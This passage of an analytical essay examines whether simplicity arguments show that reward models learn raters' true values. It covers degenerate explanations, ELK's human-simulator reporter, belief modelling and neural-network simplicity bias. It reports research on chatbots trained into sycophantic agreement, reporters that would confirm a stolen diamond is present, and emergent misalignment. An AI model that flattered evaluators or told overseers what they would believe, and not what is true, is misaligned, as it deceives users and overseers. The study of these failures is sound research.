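Proposition 8 applies to every pair (p, R), including the sensible one. If (p, R) explains the policy, so does its negative (−p, −R), and their complexities differ by at most c, because negating a pair twice restores it. If a rater's policy can be explained by valuing correctness and reasoning fairly well, it can also be explained by valuing the opposite and reasoning perversely.

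Both propositions are proved for c-reasonable languages, but neither shows that the simplest explanation is wrong. A gap of 200 bits is small compared with a million bits, but if each extra bit halves a hypothesis's probability, that gap allows odds of 2²⁰⁰ to 1 in favor of the simpler hypothesis. A reviewer of an earlier draft for the machine-learning conference NIPS (2018) raised a similar problem. The draft set no upper limit on its constant, and the number of pairs that count as among the simplest grows exponentially with that constant. For the negated pair, at least, the gap should be small in any ordinary language, since "min" is as short as "max" and changing the sign of a reward takes only a symbol or two.

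Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't help much. A penalty for running time doesn't rule out the indifferent pair, because that pair takes about as long to run as the policy itself. Counting only the complexity of the reward function favors the indifferent pair, whose reward is zero, and counting only the planner's complexity favors the greedy pair. Some people have suggested requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex. That excludes all three degenerate pairs, but it still allows a combination that uses the indifferent pair in half of all situations and the greedy pair in the rest.

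### Is the sensible explanation longer than it needs to be?

Armstrong and Mindermann can conclude that the razor selects a wrong explanation only if they also establish that the sensible pair is not close to the minimum complexity. They label this additional claim a conjecture (Conjecture 9) and describe their arguments for it as mostly qualitative.

They first argue that human biases are complicated. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account must give the size of this effect for each person and product, and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

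They also argue that someone who knew a person's whole policy would still have to make many choices about which parts of it to call mistakes. People disagree about such choices. In one study, American and Indian participants explained the same behavior differently. In another, participants disagreed about which choices between gambles were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. Finally, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to infer values from behavior without finding one.

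These arguments leave a gap because Propositions 7 and 8 don't rule out that the shortest program for the policy works by applying the sensible planner to the sensible reward. The degenerate pairs all contain the policy, so in that case they would also contain the sensible pair and be slightly longer than it. The razor would then favor the sensible pair, however complex it is, because all that matters is whether there is a shorter way to produce the same behavior.

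Supporters of the conjecture can answer that the sensible pair contains more information than the policy does, because it also shows which of the rater's choices were mistakes and how bad each one was. For the degenerate pairs this extra information is trivial, because the rater either never makes a mistake or always does the worst thing possible. Similarly, when computer files are compressed as far as possible, one that unpacks into a photograph and a detailed, unrelated drawing must be longer than one that unpacks into the photograph alone.

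But the comparison with files assumes what it is supposed to prove, that the drawing is unrelated to the photograph. If the shortest program for the rater's behavior already works by combining values with biases, an analyst can extract the map of mistakes from that program with little extra information. Even if 1,000 programs of that length or less produce the same behavior, specifying which one is meant takes only about 10 bits.

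The conjecture remains open. The NIPS reviewer at first called a closely related assumption strong and unjustified, then found the explanation of it convincing. To use the razor, though, a developer needs a reason to think that the shortest program that reproduces a rater's clicks divides into values and mistakes as people would divide it. It may not, because a brain does not obviously contain a separate store of values that the rest of it serves. A program that reproduces a brain's behavior could have dozens of parts, none of them labeled "reward". Someone would then have to decide which parts count as values, and the program's length would not help them decide.

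Another option is to forbid the three degenerate pairs, which takes only a couple of bits of extra information. But this leaves similar pairs, such as one that matches the greedy pair on history questions and the sensible pair on everything else. Excluding those takes more bits, and an analyst who keeps adding exclusions may end up specifying the right answer by hand. That concern is fair, but nobody has shown how many exclusions would be needed. A few well-chosen assumptions might rule out most of the bad explanations at once.

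### Would the same argument undermine physics?

This argument has an easy analogue in physics, and an argument that defeated Occam's razor everywhere would be hard to believe. Physicists explain events with laws L and starting conditions C, where L(C) gives everything that happens. A degenerate rival has no starting conditions and a single "law" that lists every event. It need not be much longer than the best theory, because its law can use that theory to generate the list. Making two changes that cancel, like the two minus signs, also turns any theory into a rival that gives the same events.

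*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a blog post by one of the paper's authors, grants that physics also has pairs of theories that no evidence could distinguish. Its example is "Angel General Relativity", in which tiny invisible angels push particles around exactly as Einstein's equations require. Choosing between this theory and Einstein's makes no practical difference, because both make the same predictions. Two explanations of a rater's behavior can also make the same predictions, but an AI system built to satisfy the rater's values would do different things depending on which it used.

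This answer needs some care, because people use physics to work out what would have happened under other conditions, as well as to predict what will happen. A law that merely lists events gives absurd answers to questions about other conditions. For instance, it would imply that posting nuclear launch codes on the internet would have changed nothing. In physics, experimenters can often create the other conditions and show that such a law is wrong. But Armstrong and Mindermann's analyst already knows what the rater would do under all conditions, so further experiments on the rater's choices would reveal nothing new.

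The answer therefore succeeds, and it fits Skalse and colleagues' test, in which an ambiguity is harmless if every candidate gives the same result in use. Theories that agree on every prediction pass this test when people use them to predict, but explanations of a rater fail it when used to decide what a chatbot should aim for, because they can lead to different aims.

### From raters to reward models

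The developer can still investigate what function a reward model computes, because they have the network and can run it on any answer to test whether scores rise with length or fall with errors in the answer. But the result shows that even if the developer knew the function exactly, simplicity alone would not establish that it is the raters' values rather than their values plus their errors.

In practice, developers specify the planner in advance. The Bradley-Terry formula is a planner, because it assumes that raters' errors are random and are less likely when the options differ more in value. Researchers call this assumption noisy rationality or Boltzmann rationality. It makes the problem solvable, but it also means that every systematic mistake counts as a value.

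*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a formula that shows how easily this happens. If π(a|s) is the probability that a person takes action a in situation s, then the reward

r(s, a) = log π(a|s)

always fits the behavior perfectly. Suppose a rater picks the long wrong answer 80% of the time. The formula gives it a score of log 0.8, or −0.22, and gives the short correct answer log 0.2, or −1.61. The difference is 1.39, and σ(1.39) is 0.8, exactly the rate observed. The fit is the same whether the rater loves long answers or can't spot the error.

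How much a wrong planner matters depends on how it is wrong. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) summarizes earlier results showing that assuming noisy rationality leads to the right best actions only if people take the best action most often. The rater in the example does not do this. The paper also cites results showing that in some settings with continuous actions, such as steering, a tiny error in the assumed planner can produce an almost arbitrarily large error in the inferred values.

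Weaker assumptions about how people choose are more likely to hold, but they support fewer conclusions about what people value. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers a person who is still learning and assumes only that they have "no regret", which roughly means that in the long run they do about as well as if they had known the best course from the start. In general, an observer can recover only the preferred action in each situation from this person's behavior. Assuming noisy (Boltzmann) rationality instead gives guarantees about the whole reward function. But a perfectly Boltzmann-rational person would have to know the exact value of every option, and few raters know how good each answer is.

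### Human simulators and direct translators

The same distinction applies to what a network learns from people's judgments. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part, the predictor, forecasts what a camera will show. Another, the reporter, answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People train the reporter on scenes simple enough for them to judge.

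Two kinds of reporter could fit their judgments. A direct translator puts what the predictor's internal calculations imply about the diamond into human terms. A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from watching the video. They give the same answers on the training scenes. But if a thief steals the diamond and makes the camera show a fake picture of it, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is there.

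A reward model analogous to the direct translator would score an answer by whether it is correct, as far as the network can tell, while one analogous to the human simulator would score it by whether a rater would think it correct. These are close to the hypotheses "rewards correctness" and "predicts the rater's pick" in the example of the 1,000 pairs.

Christiano and colleagues considered penalizing complexity to favor the direct translator, which needs only a kind of dictionary, over the human simulator, which has to include a whole model of how people reason. But they found a counterexample. If the predictor represents a room as atoms or fields, the dictionary entry for "diamond" may be very long, and it can get longer as the predictor grows. The human simulator's length depends only on the human, so with a large enough predictor, the simulator is simpler. They were looking for worst cases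 and describe this one as not particularly realistic, so it does not show that large reward models are usually human simulators.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a later proposal, to favor reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state, and gives a counterexample to it too. A human simulator could vary its answers by using that state as a source of random numbers. If human simulators are much simpler and faster to begin with, this one would still be the simpler and faster reporter.

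The two reporters fit the labels equally well until the labels contain mistakes, which a human simulator can copy but a direct translator can't. In the example, "rewards correctness" fails to match the rater's pick in nine of the 1,000 pairs. Reproducing all the picks from correctness therefore requires a list of the nine exceptions, which takes about 71 bits. "Predicts the rater's pick" needs no list if those nine picks follow a rule, such as choosing the longer answer when the facts are hard to check. In that case, correctness gives the shorter description only if its program is at least 71 bits shorter than the program that predicts the rater's pick. With a million pairs and the same error rate, listing the 9,000 exceptions would take about 74,000 bits, so more data of the same kind would favor the human simulator.

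This applies only to systematic errors. If the rater's nine slips were random, a simulator could not predict them either, and would have no advantage. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*. They think a network's bias toward simple functions may correct some errors in human feedback, but they expect systematic errors to persist, because a simple bad rule such as "agree with the user" can account for many labels at once. They cite experiments by Burns and colleagues in which strong models trained on weaker models' labels avoided some of the weaker models' errors but not all.

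Christiano and colleagues are fairly hopeful about reducing mistakes in the data. People could penalize only answers they are confident are wrong, and an AI critic could point out where a person's judgment might have failed. The fewer labels training needs, the higher the error rate it can tolerate. If 10,000 labels are enough to produce the direct translator, an error rate well below one in 10,000 would do no harm. But they see the choice between the two reporters as the deeper problem, because both would fit even perfect labels equally well.

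### Modeling what raters believe

If raters' mistakes come from false beliefs, a developer could try to describe those beliefs. In one early experiment, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand and rewarded it for grasping a ball when it was only in front of the ball. They valued grasping and believed they had seen it, so the developer should apply their approval to grasping and not to what the hand actually did.

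Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, turn this idea into mathematics. Suppose a person cares about several features of an AI system's behavior, and let R(ω) be how much the person values feature ω. Let λ(ω) be the amount of the feature that is really there, and ε(ω) the amount the person believes is there. Then

true value = Σ λ(ω) R(ω), and feedback = Σ ε(ω) R(ω),

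where each sum covers all the features. If the developer knows λ and ε, the feedback gives a set of linear equations for R.

One of their examples is a person who evaluates computer code and cares about security holes, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. Suppose this person values validity at 2 and a security hole at −5. If they miss a hole in a valid program, they give the program a 2, although its true value is −3. If they never notice a hole in any program, their feedback contains no information about how much holes matter to them, and it is equally consistent with their liking holes.

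The developer can repair this by adding one valid program with an obvious hole. The person notices the hole and gives the program −3. The difference between the two scores shows that a hole is worth −5. If the developer also knows that the person missed a hole in the first program, the developer can correct its score from 2 to −3 and so get the right values from feedback that contains a mistake.

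This depends on the developer knowing what the person believed. Lang and Forré point out that a trivial belief model with a single feature, "goodness", always fits any true values and any feedback. No list of features could be simpler, but the model is useless because the developer would already have to know the true values to write it down. They also show that the developer can do without the exact belief model if they have one that is flexible enough to represent it and still leaves no ambiguity about values. They suggest building such models from the internal representations of large AI models, but the paper is theoretical and doesn't test this.

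Harris and colleagues tried a related approach in practice, telling a chatbot during training how reliable its evaluator was instead of inferring values from feedback. In one experiment, the chatbot had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was right. It earned 1 point for rejecting a wrong answer and s points for accepting one. The value of s varied between 0.5 and 1.5, so some evaluators rewarded agreement more than accuracy. A label in the prompt described how suggestible the evaluator was. After training, the researchers gave the chatbot a label it had never seen, describing an evaluator who could not be swayed at all.

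| Training | Wrongly accepted the user's answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No label | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Labels shuffled at random | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Correct labels | 21.6% | 73.8% |

Six of the nine training runs with correct labels worked well, but the other three left the chatbot about as ready to agree as before, a difference not visible in the averages. In a second experiment, on political writing, the researchers trained chatbots on slanted articles. Labeling the slant raised the share of even-handed answers from 49.8% to 64.8%, but the original chatbot, which had never seen the slanted articles, scored 82.0%. Both experiments were small, as the researchers acknowledge. The researchers could also describe the evaluators' flaws accurately because they had created those flaws themselves, an advantage developers usually lack.

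### Assumptions about values

Armstrong and Mindermann observe that people judge each other's preferences and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Since behavior and simplicity are not enough to do this, people must share some further assumptions about which values are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. They compare the problem with David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without an extra premise. They hope that a few simple assumptions, with enough data, would be sufficient.

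An appendix to the paper gives the example of Alice, who is playing poker against Bob and has a very strong hand that loses only if Bob holds the last two tens. Bob has been playing confidently, and Alice stays in the hand. Perhaps she wants to win money and has worked out that Bob probably doesn't have the tens. Or perhaps she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win, and his confidence has convinced her that he has them. In this hand the two reward functions are exact opposites, as in Proposition 8, and both explain what she did. But if we could see that her reasoning used the odds of the cards and not Bob's manner, we would conclude that she wanted the money. This assumes that we can tell what each part of her reasoning represents, which is hard in a computer program and harder in a brain.

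A developer could ask raters for their reasons, or show them the errors they missed and let them choose again. If a rater switches to the short correct answer after learning that the long one is wrong, most people would call the first choice a mistake. That judgment rests on a sensible normative assumption, but a general rule of trusting the better-informed choice can go wrong. A comment under *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* gives heroin as an example. Someone who tried it would probably then behave as if they wanted it, so an AI system that trusted choices made after experience might conclude that people want heroin and are mistaken to avoid it.

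Another approach is to study people in tasks where their values are not in doubt. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a player serving in a game, who can be assumed to want to win. Researchers who know the reward can then infer the player's beliefs from the player's choices. Schwarzer and colleagues train a network to infer rewards from behavior, using examples where the rewards are known, so no one has to write down a planner. Their method did well on simulated robot tasks, even with poor demonstrations, but its guarantee requires that people behave the same way in new cases as in the training examples.

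For a reward model, arithmetic questions could play this role. Suppose a rater compares 500 pairs of answers to such questions, and the choices show a bonus of 0.4 points per 100 words, even when the longer answer is wrong and adds nothing. The developer can reasonably treat the bonus as an error and subtract it when using the same rater's judgments of medical answers, which are harder to check. This correction assumes that length misleads the rater to the same degree in medicine, and that patients don't benefit from longer explanations. Further tests could check the first assumption. The second depends partly on what makes a medical answer good, which the developer has to decide before choosing what to subtract.

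## Which simple functions neural networks learn

The learner's bias could still support the truth premise by providing a causal reason why a simple hypothesis about a trained model would be true. That depends on whether training favors simple functions, and on which kind of simplicity it favors.

### A built-in Occam's razor

A large network can represent a vast number of functions that fit its training data, and most of them do badly on new cases. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) asked why training so often finds one of the good ones. They worked with functions that take seven yes-or-no inputs and return yes or no. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ such functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. They wrote each function's answers in order as a string of 128 bits and estimated its complexity, K, with a measure related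 to the compression method behind zip files.

They gave a ten-layer network random weights 100 million times, without training it, and recorded which function it computed each time. Simple functions came up far more often than complex ones, with a probability that fell roughly as

P(f) ∝ 2^(−K(f)).

This has the same form as the prior that halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit, but it describes a network's behavior rather than an analyst's beliefs.

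The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, which cancels the preference for each simple function. A random network is therefore about equally likely to compute a function at any level of complexity. The preference starts to matter when there are data to fit. Suppose the true function takes 20 bits to describe, and training reveals its answers for 64 of the 128 inputs. The true function has about one part in 2²⁰ of the probability at its own level. At the highest level, where functions look random, only about one in 2⁶⁴ matches all 64 answers. After training, the true function is about 2⁴⁴ times as probable as all the functions at the highest level combined. If the true function takes 80 bits, the functions at the highest level are together about 2¹⁶ times as probable as the true one, and the network will probably learn the wrong function.

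Mingard and colleagues tested this by weakening the preference for simple functions. In networks with a certain activation function (the formula each unit applies to its input), drawing the starting weights from a wider range makes complex functions more common. They trained networks with strong and weak preferences on 64 inputs until the networks made no errors, then tested them on the other 64. Networks with the strong preference did much better when the target was simple. Their advantage shrank as the target became more complex, and both kinds of network did badly on very complex targets.

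Even the weak preference made the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function, but complex functions are so numerous that the network usually found one of those. Similarly, in tests on handwritten digits and small photographs, networks with a weaker preference for simplicity made more errors. The difference narrowed when the researchers made the digit task more complex by corrupting a quarter or half of the training labels.

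These experiments are good evidence that some networks have a built-in preference for simple functions, but they also show that this preference helps only if the target is simple. The target in reward-model training is whatever best predicts the raters' choices, which need not be what the developers wanted. Mingard and colleagues add that much of the recent progress in large models such as GPT-4 probably comes from other biases, which the training algorithm introduces.

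### When the simple feature is the wrong one

Five years earlier, *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) had shown how the same preference can go wrong. In one example, the task is to tell white swans from bears. Color works except for polar bears, while shape works almost always but takes a more complicated rule. Color is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the training labels but is not the property the designers intended.

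One experiment joined pictures of handwritten digits to photographs, always pairing a zero with a car and a one with a truck. Four standard image networks learned to classify the pairs perfectly. Shuffling the photographs among the pairs did not change their answers, but shuffling the digits reduced their accuracy to chance. The photographs were learnable, since one of the networks reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on them alone.

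Neural networks can rely on a simple feature even when complex features are more reliable. Shah and colleagues built artificial data with one simple feature that could predict at most 95% of the labels and many complex features that each predicted all of them. Small networks trained on these data classified about 95% of new cases correctly, but their accuracy fell to 50% when the researchers scrambled the simple feature. When the researchers removed the simple feature from the data, the same networks learned to use the complex ones and reached 100%. The researchers designed these data sets to bring out the problem, so the results do not show how often it occurs elsewhere.

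These experiments measured simplicity by how many straight pieces the boundary between the two classes needs. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) instead measured how easily a feature can be read off the network's internal state before any training. When two features predicted the labels equally well, networks favored the one that was easier to read off, and they sometimes favored it over a more predictive feature. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) points out that predictive power alone therefore does not determine which feature a network will use.

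In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found that the preference for simple functions depends heavily on the network's activation function. Many networks use ReLU, which turns negative inputs into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The researchers searched automatically for replacements. An inner loop trained a network with a candidate function, and an outer loop adjusted the function to improve the network's results on data held out from training. They measured a trained network's complexity by how much its output wiggled along straight lines between training examples.

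The search found little to improve when networks sorted images into classes. Starting from ReLU, it arrived at something very like GeLU, a smoothed version that is already in wide use. The results were different when the network had to express the class as a single number, such as 7 for a picture of a seven, with the researchers rounding its output to the nearest class:

| Images | Accuracy with ReLU | Accuracy with a learned activation function |
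|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 76.7% | 79.7% |
| Clothing | 73.9% | 75.1% |
| House numbers | 42.9% | 54.1% |
| Small photographs | 16.1% | 22.6% |

The improved networks computed more complex functions than the ReLU networks. On 16 real tabular data sets, ReLU networks generally did worse than decision trees, and learned activation functions closed the gap. The best level of complexity varied across data sets. On 22 tasks such as modular addition, a single activation function learned from all of them raised average accuracy from 19.9% to 61.5%.

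Teney and colleagues also tested networks on images that join digits and photographs, this time with ten classes of each. A ReLU network relied on the digits and did no better than chance when only the photographs were informative. Changing the activation function moved the network toward the digits or the photographs, although with enough training it still came to rely mainly on the digits. The training images were the same throughout, so an analyst could not have predicted the difference by looking for the simplest rule that fit the data. The networks were small, and on the house numbers, networks with equally complex functions differed in accuracy, so complexity was not the only thing that mattered.

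### Paying for a rule in bits

If networks sometimes use a simple feature and sometimes a complex one, a useful theory should predict when they switch. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) proposes one based on description length. Suppose a sender wants to give the labels for N training examples to a receiver who already has the examples. The sender can first send a rule for predicting the labels, then any corrections it needs. A rule that predicts the labels well takes longer to describe but needs fewer corrections.

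The cost of a correction depends on how much probability the rule gave to the actual label. A label to which the rule gave a probability of p costs −log₂ p bits. That is 1 bit if the rule gave it 50%, about 0.32 bits at 80%, and about 0.07 bits at 95%. Some of this cost is unavoidable because the labels are partly random, and since it is the same for every rule, one can leave it out. The total for a rule is then

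total cost = description length of the rule + N × excess bits per label,

where the excess is the average number of bits the rule wastes compared with the best possible predictions. Marty and colleagues' hypothesis is that a network trained on N examples behaves as if it had chosen the rule with the lowest total.

The description length is paid once, and the excess is paid again for every example. With few examples, a short and inaccurate rule has the lowest total. As N grows, the savings from a more accurate rule eventually cover its extra length. If rule 1 is shorter and rule 2 is more accurate, the switch comes at

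N = (length of rule 2 − length of rule 1) / (excess of rule 1 − excess of rule 2).

Marty and colleagues distinguish two scenarios. In Scenario A, a shortcut is simpler than the intended feature but predicts the labels less well. The network uses the shortcut until it has enough data for the intended feature's better predictions to outweigh its added complexity, so more data helps. In Scenario B, the intended feature is simpler, but a more complicated rule predicts the training labels better by exploiting details that may not hold elsewhere. With enough data, the network switches to the complicated rule and then does worse on cases where those details change. A developer facing Scenario B would do better to stop collecting data of the same kind.

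### Digits, colors and watermarks

Marty and colleagues tested the account by having networks judge whether a handwritten digit was 5 or higher. The digits were red or green, and in some versions each image also had a watermark, a column of 32 black or white pixels along its right edge.

In Scenario A, the digit always gave the right label. Color was an easy shortcut that agreed with the label in 75% of images.

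In Scenario B, the researchers flipped 15% of the labels, so a network that read the digits perfectly could be right only 85% of the time. Half the images used red for high labels and green for low ones, and the other half used the reverse, so color alone did not predict the label. Each image's watermark came from one of two banks of 50 patterns, one for each color code, so it identified which code applied. A network that memorized all 100 patterns could combine the watermark with the color to get every label right, including the flipped ones, without using the digit's shape.

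The researchers needed a description length for each rule, and nobody can compute the shortest program. They used the network's own learning curve. For each feature, they shuffled everything else in the images so that only that feature was informative, then trained networks on larger and larger samples. Until a network has learned the rule, it wastes bits on each new label. Adding up the waste gives the estimate

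length of the rule ≈ Σ [log₂ p_final(yᵢ) − log₂ pᵢ(yᵢ)],

where pᵢ(yᵢ) is the probability that the network gives to label i after training on the earlier labels, and p_final(yᵢ) is the probability it gives after training on all of them. On this measure, a simple rule is one that the network learns from few examples.

They then trained new networks on images containing all the features, at many sample sizes. To find which feature each network relied on, they shuffled one feature at a time and measured the drop in accuracy. The networks switched from color to digit in Scenario A and from digit to watermark in Scenario B, at close to the predicted sample sizes. When the color was less reliable, networks switched to digits with fewer samples, and adding watermark patterns meant that the switch to watermarks required more samples, as the formula implies. Across all the versions, the correlation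 between predicted and observed switching points was 0.976.

This is a strong result for a theory with so few parts, though the networks had only two hidden layers and were trained on a toy task. The theory assumes that each rule uses separate features, so it predicts a sudden switch between rules, while real networks switched gradually and used a mixture of the rules in between.

For the argument from simplicity, the way Marty and colleagues measured length matters more than these limits. They trained the same kind of network on each feature separately and used the results to predict what it would do with all of them together. They did not count the words in a description or the lines in a program. The high correlation therefore supports a claim about rules that are short in the learner's own code, but not about rules that are short in English.

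### Three rules for a reward model

To see what the account would imply for a reward model, suppose a developer trains one on N comparisons and it could learn any of three rules. The length rule favors longer answers, and the quality rule favors better ones. The rater model, a kind of human simulator, predicts all the rater's choices, including the mistakes.

| Rule | Description length | Excess bits per comparison |
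|---|---|---|
| Length rule | 20 | 0.10 |
| Quality rule | 2,000 | 0.02 |
| Rater model | 5,000 | 0 |

The quality rule wastes 0.02 bits per comparison because the rater sometimes picks the worse answer for predictable reasons. It becomes cheaper than the length rule when N passes (2,000 − 20) / (0.10 − 0.02), which is 24,750. The rater model becomes cheaper than the quality rule when N passes (5,000 − 2,000) / 0.02, which is 150,000. The totals at four sizes are:

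| Comparisons | Length rule | Quality rule | Rater model | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 120 | 2,020 | 5,000 | Length rule |
| 10,000 | 1,020 | 2,200 | 5,000 | Length rule |
| 50,000 | 5,020 | 3,000 | 5,000 | Quality rule |
| 200,000 | 20,020 | 6,000 | 5,000 | Rater model |

As the number of comparisons grows, the same bias in the same learner leads first to the shortcut, then to the intended property, and then to the rater's errors. An analyst who always guesses the shortest rule will be wrong from 24,750 comparisons onward, while one who always guesses quality will be right only between 24,750 and 150,000. Both could be using Occam's razor in good faith. The switch at 150,000 is an example of Scenario B, and adding more comparisons from the same rater cannot reverse it.

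The developer can move the switching points by changing the data. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) describes methods that train on ties, pairs of answers that differ in something like length but not in quality. Such pairs make the length rule less accurate. If they raised its excess from 0.10 to 0.22 bits and nothing else changed, the switch to the quality rule would come at 9,900 comparisons. Better labels can delay the switch to the rater model. If the rater made fewer predictable mistakes and the quality rule's excess fell from 0.02 to 0.005 bits, that switch would come at 600,000 comparisons, assuming the rater model still took 5,000 bits.

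Removing a shortcut from real data is harder than the example suggests, because length often carries some information about quality. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study in which balancing the lengths of the answers made scores depend less on length but also lowered accuracy. On prompts where raters wanted a longer answer, the failure rate more than doubled.

### What pretraining makes cheap

A reward model starts as a language model pretrained on a huge amount of text, and this pretraining changes which rules are easy to learn. A network that already represents whether an answer is correct only has to learn to connect that information to the score. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining makes complex rules easier to learn in this way, but they did not test it, since all their networks began with random weights.

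Suppose pretraining cuts the quality rule in the example from 2,000 bits to 200. The switch from length to quality then comes at 180 / 0.08, or 2,250 comparisons, instead of 24,750. If the rater model still takes 5,000 bits, it does not replace the quality rule until 240,000 comparisons. In this hopeful case, the property the developer wants takes fewer bits to describe and stays the best choice for most realistic amounts of data.

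But a language model also learns a lot about people, including how they misjudge things. If pretraining also cuts the rater model to 500 bits, the rater model overtakes the quality rule at 15,000 comparisons. If pretraining cuts it below 245 bits, the quality rule never takes the fewest bits, because the length and quality rules both take 245 bits at the point where they cross. We can't tell which case applies just from knowing that a model was pretrained.

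Experiments on images show that pretraining can remove one shortcut and add another. *ModelDiff* (2022) compared networks trained to tell land birds from water birds, some from scratch and some after pretraining on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. Adding a yellow patch to an image made the networks trained from scratch 9% more confident, on average, that it showed a land bird, presumably because some land birds in the data were yellow. The patch made the pretrained networks 2% less confident. Adding human faces to the background had no effect on the networks trained from scratch but made the pretrained ones 3% more confident that the image showed a land bird.

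*Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) builds on an earlier, similar result. In 2021, Lovering and colleagues found that two factors predict how much a feature influences a fine-tuned language model: how easily the model can extract the feature after pretraining, and how much evidence the fine-tuning data provide for it. These factors correspond fairly well to the two terms in the cost formula.

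For reward models, the most direct evidence comes from Christian and colleagues, whose models built on Llama and Gemma kept different values after training on identical comparisons. They traced the difference to the base models, whose word probabilities already leaned the same way before any fine-tuning. They also compared versions of the two families that the developers had trained to follow instructions, in 21 pairings of different sizes. In every pairing, Llama leaned more toward "Freedom" and Gemma more toward "Love", and the gap mostly grew with model size. A large gap also remained between two existing reward models trained on more than 630,000 comparisons, but their training method was designed to preserve some of the base model's abilities and may have preserved its leanings too.

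The formula for a rule's total bits may explain why such differences can last. Few comparisons of chatbot answers bear on whether love is greater than freedom, so rules that disagree about it use nearly the same number of excess bits per comparison. If two rules have exactly the same excess, the one that starts with the lower total will always have the lower total, however large N becomes. The gap did narrow with more data in Christian and colleagues' experiments, so their comparisons must have carried some relevant information.

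Pretraining can also affect how widely a behavior spreads. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) used artificial tasks, each with a normal version and a "misaligned" version that gives the wrong kind of output. The researchers pretrained models on different shares of the misaligned version, then briefly fine-tuned them to misbehave on one task in one domain. For a hard task, raising the share from 32.5% to 100% increased the spread to other domains, relative to the effect in the trained domain, from about 0.20 to 0.37. For an easy task, the figure stayed between about 0.27 and 0.31 at every share. This is what one would expect if the hard behavior became simple to learn only after earlier practice and the easy one was simple to learn without it.

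### Simple for whom?

An analyst can badly misjudge which hypotheses are simple for a neural network to learn. Fine-tuning a language model on harmful examples from one narrow field can make it give malicious answers on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. Most people would probably consider "behave badly in this field" the more cautious reading of such data, since it goes no further than the examples. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* reports that experts failed to predict the effect in a survey registered before the results were known.

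The paper's explanation is that the general behavior is easier for the model to learn. To train a model to misbehave only in the narrow field, the researchers had to add a penalty that kept its other answers close to the original model's. Their blog post, *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, reports that when they removed the penalty and continued training, the model went back to misbehaving generally. The general solution also fitted the training data better for a given size of change to the weights, and it was more robust when the researchers perturbed those weights. They leave open why pretraining produces a general notion of evil that is so easy to learn. After the fact, one can point out that "be evil" is a short instruction, but the experts could not have predicted how much harder the narrow behavior would be to learn by counting words, since "be evil in this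 field" is only three words longer.

Some researchers even treat simplicity as a warning. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that a problem engineers have failed to solve for decades is unlikely to have a trivial solution. If a very small network solves it, even on held-out test data, the network has probably found a shortcut. The paper therefore uses small networks to detect shortcuts. Judging answers to all kinds of questions is surely a hard problem in this sense, so if a tiny network matches the raters' choices nearly as well as a large one, developers should worry about what the large one has learned.

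A bias toward simple functions may make it likely that a network learned something simple and unlikely that it learned what we wanted. If training experiments show that the network learned something simple, it would be a mistake to conclude that it learned to reward quality just because the phrase "rewards quality" is short.

The learner's bias can therefore support a version of the truth premise, namely that among rules that fit the data about equally well, the learner has most likely learned the one that is easiest for it to learn after this pretraining. A developer can test and use this version without settling what simplicity is in general. For instance, the developer could train the base model on comparisons in which only length is informative, then on comparisons in which only correctness is, and count how many of each it needs before it predicts well. Reading features off the base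 model before training would be a quicker but rougher guide, as *What shapes feature representations?* suggests for untrained networks. With either method, the developer can compare only the rules that somebody has thought of.

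## What changes when a model has billions of parameters

Many of the networks in these experiments were small, but a modern reward model often has billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. At that size, some common ways of judging simplicity no longer work, and neither do the classical guarantees that link simple classes of hypotheses to good predictions. But because the model is a file on a computer, a developer can copy it, run it on any answer and look inside it. This allows tests of hypotheses that would be impossible to run on a planet or a person.

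### Many parameters, simple functions

The sine curves showed that a class with one parameter can have infinite capacity. A model with many parameters can also compute a simple function. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, fits data with polynomials that include powers of x up to x¹⁵⁰, adding a penalty that grows with the power. If the data lie near a straight line, the fitted curve is nearly straight, because using the higher powers would increase the penalty more than it would reduce the error. The same polynomial can still fit noise perfectly, since the penalty favors functions that rely less on high powers without ruling out the others.

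Large neural networks seem to behave in a similar way. Wilson cites evidence that larger models, once trained, take up less memory when compressed than smaller ones. One suggested reason is that in a larger network, a greater share of the weight settings that fit the data compute something simple, so training is more likely to find one of them. Wilson considers the full explanation an open question. A developer can't conclude from size alone that a reward model with 8 billion parameters has learned a complicated rule, or that one with 100 million has learned a simple one.

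### Networks that fit random labels

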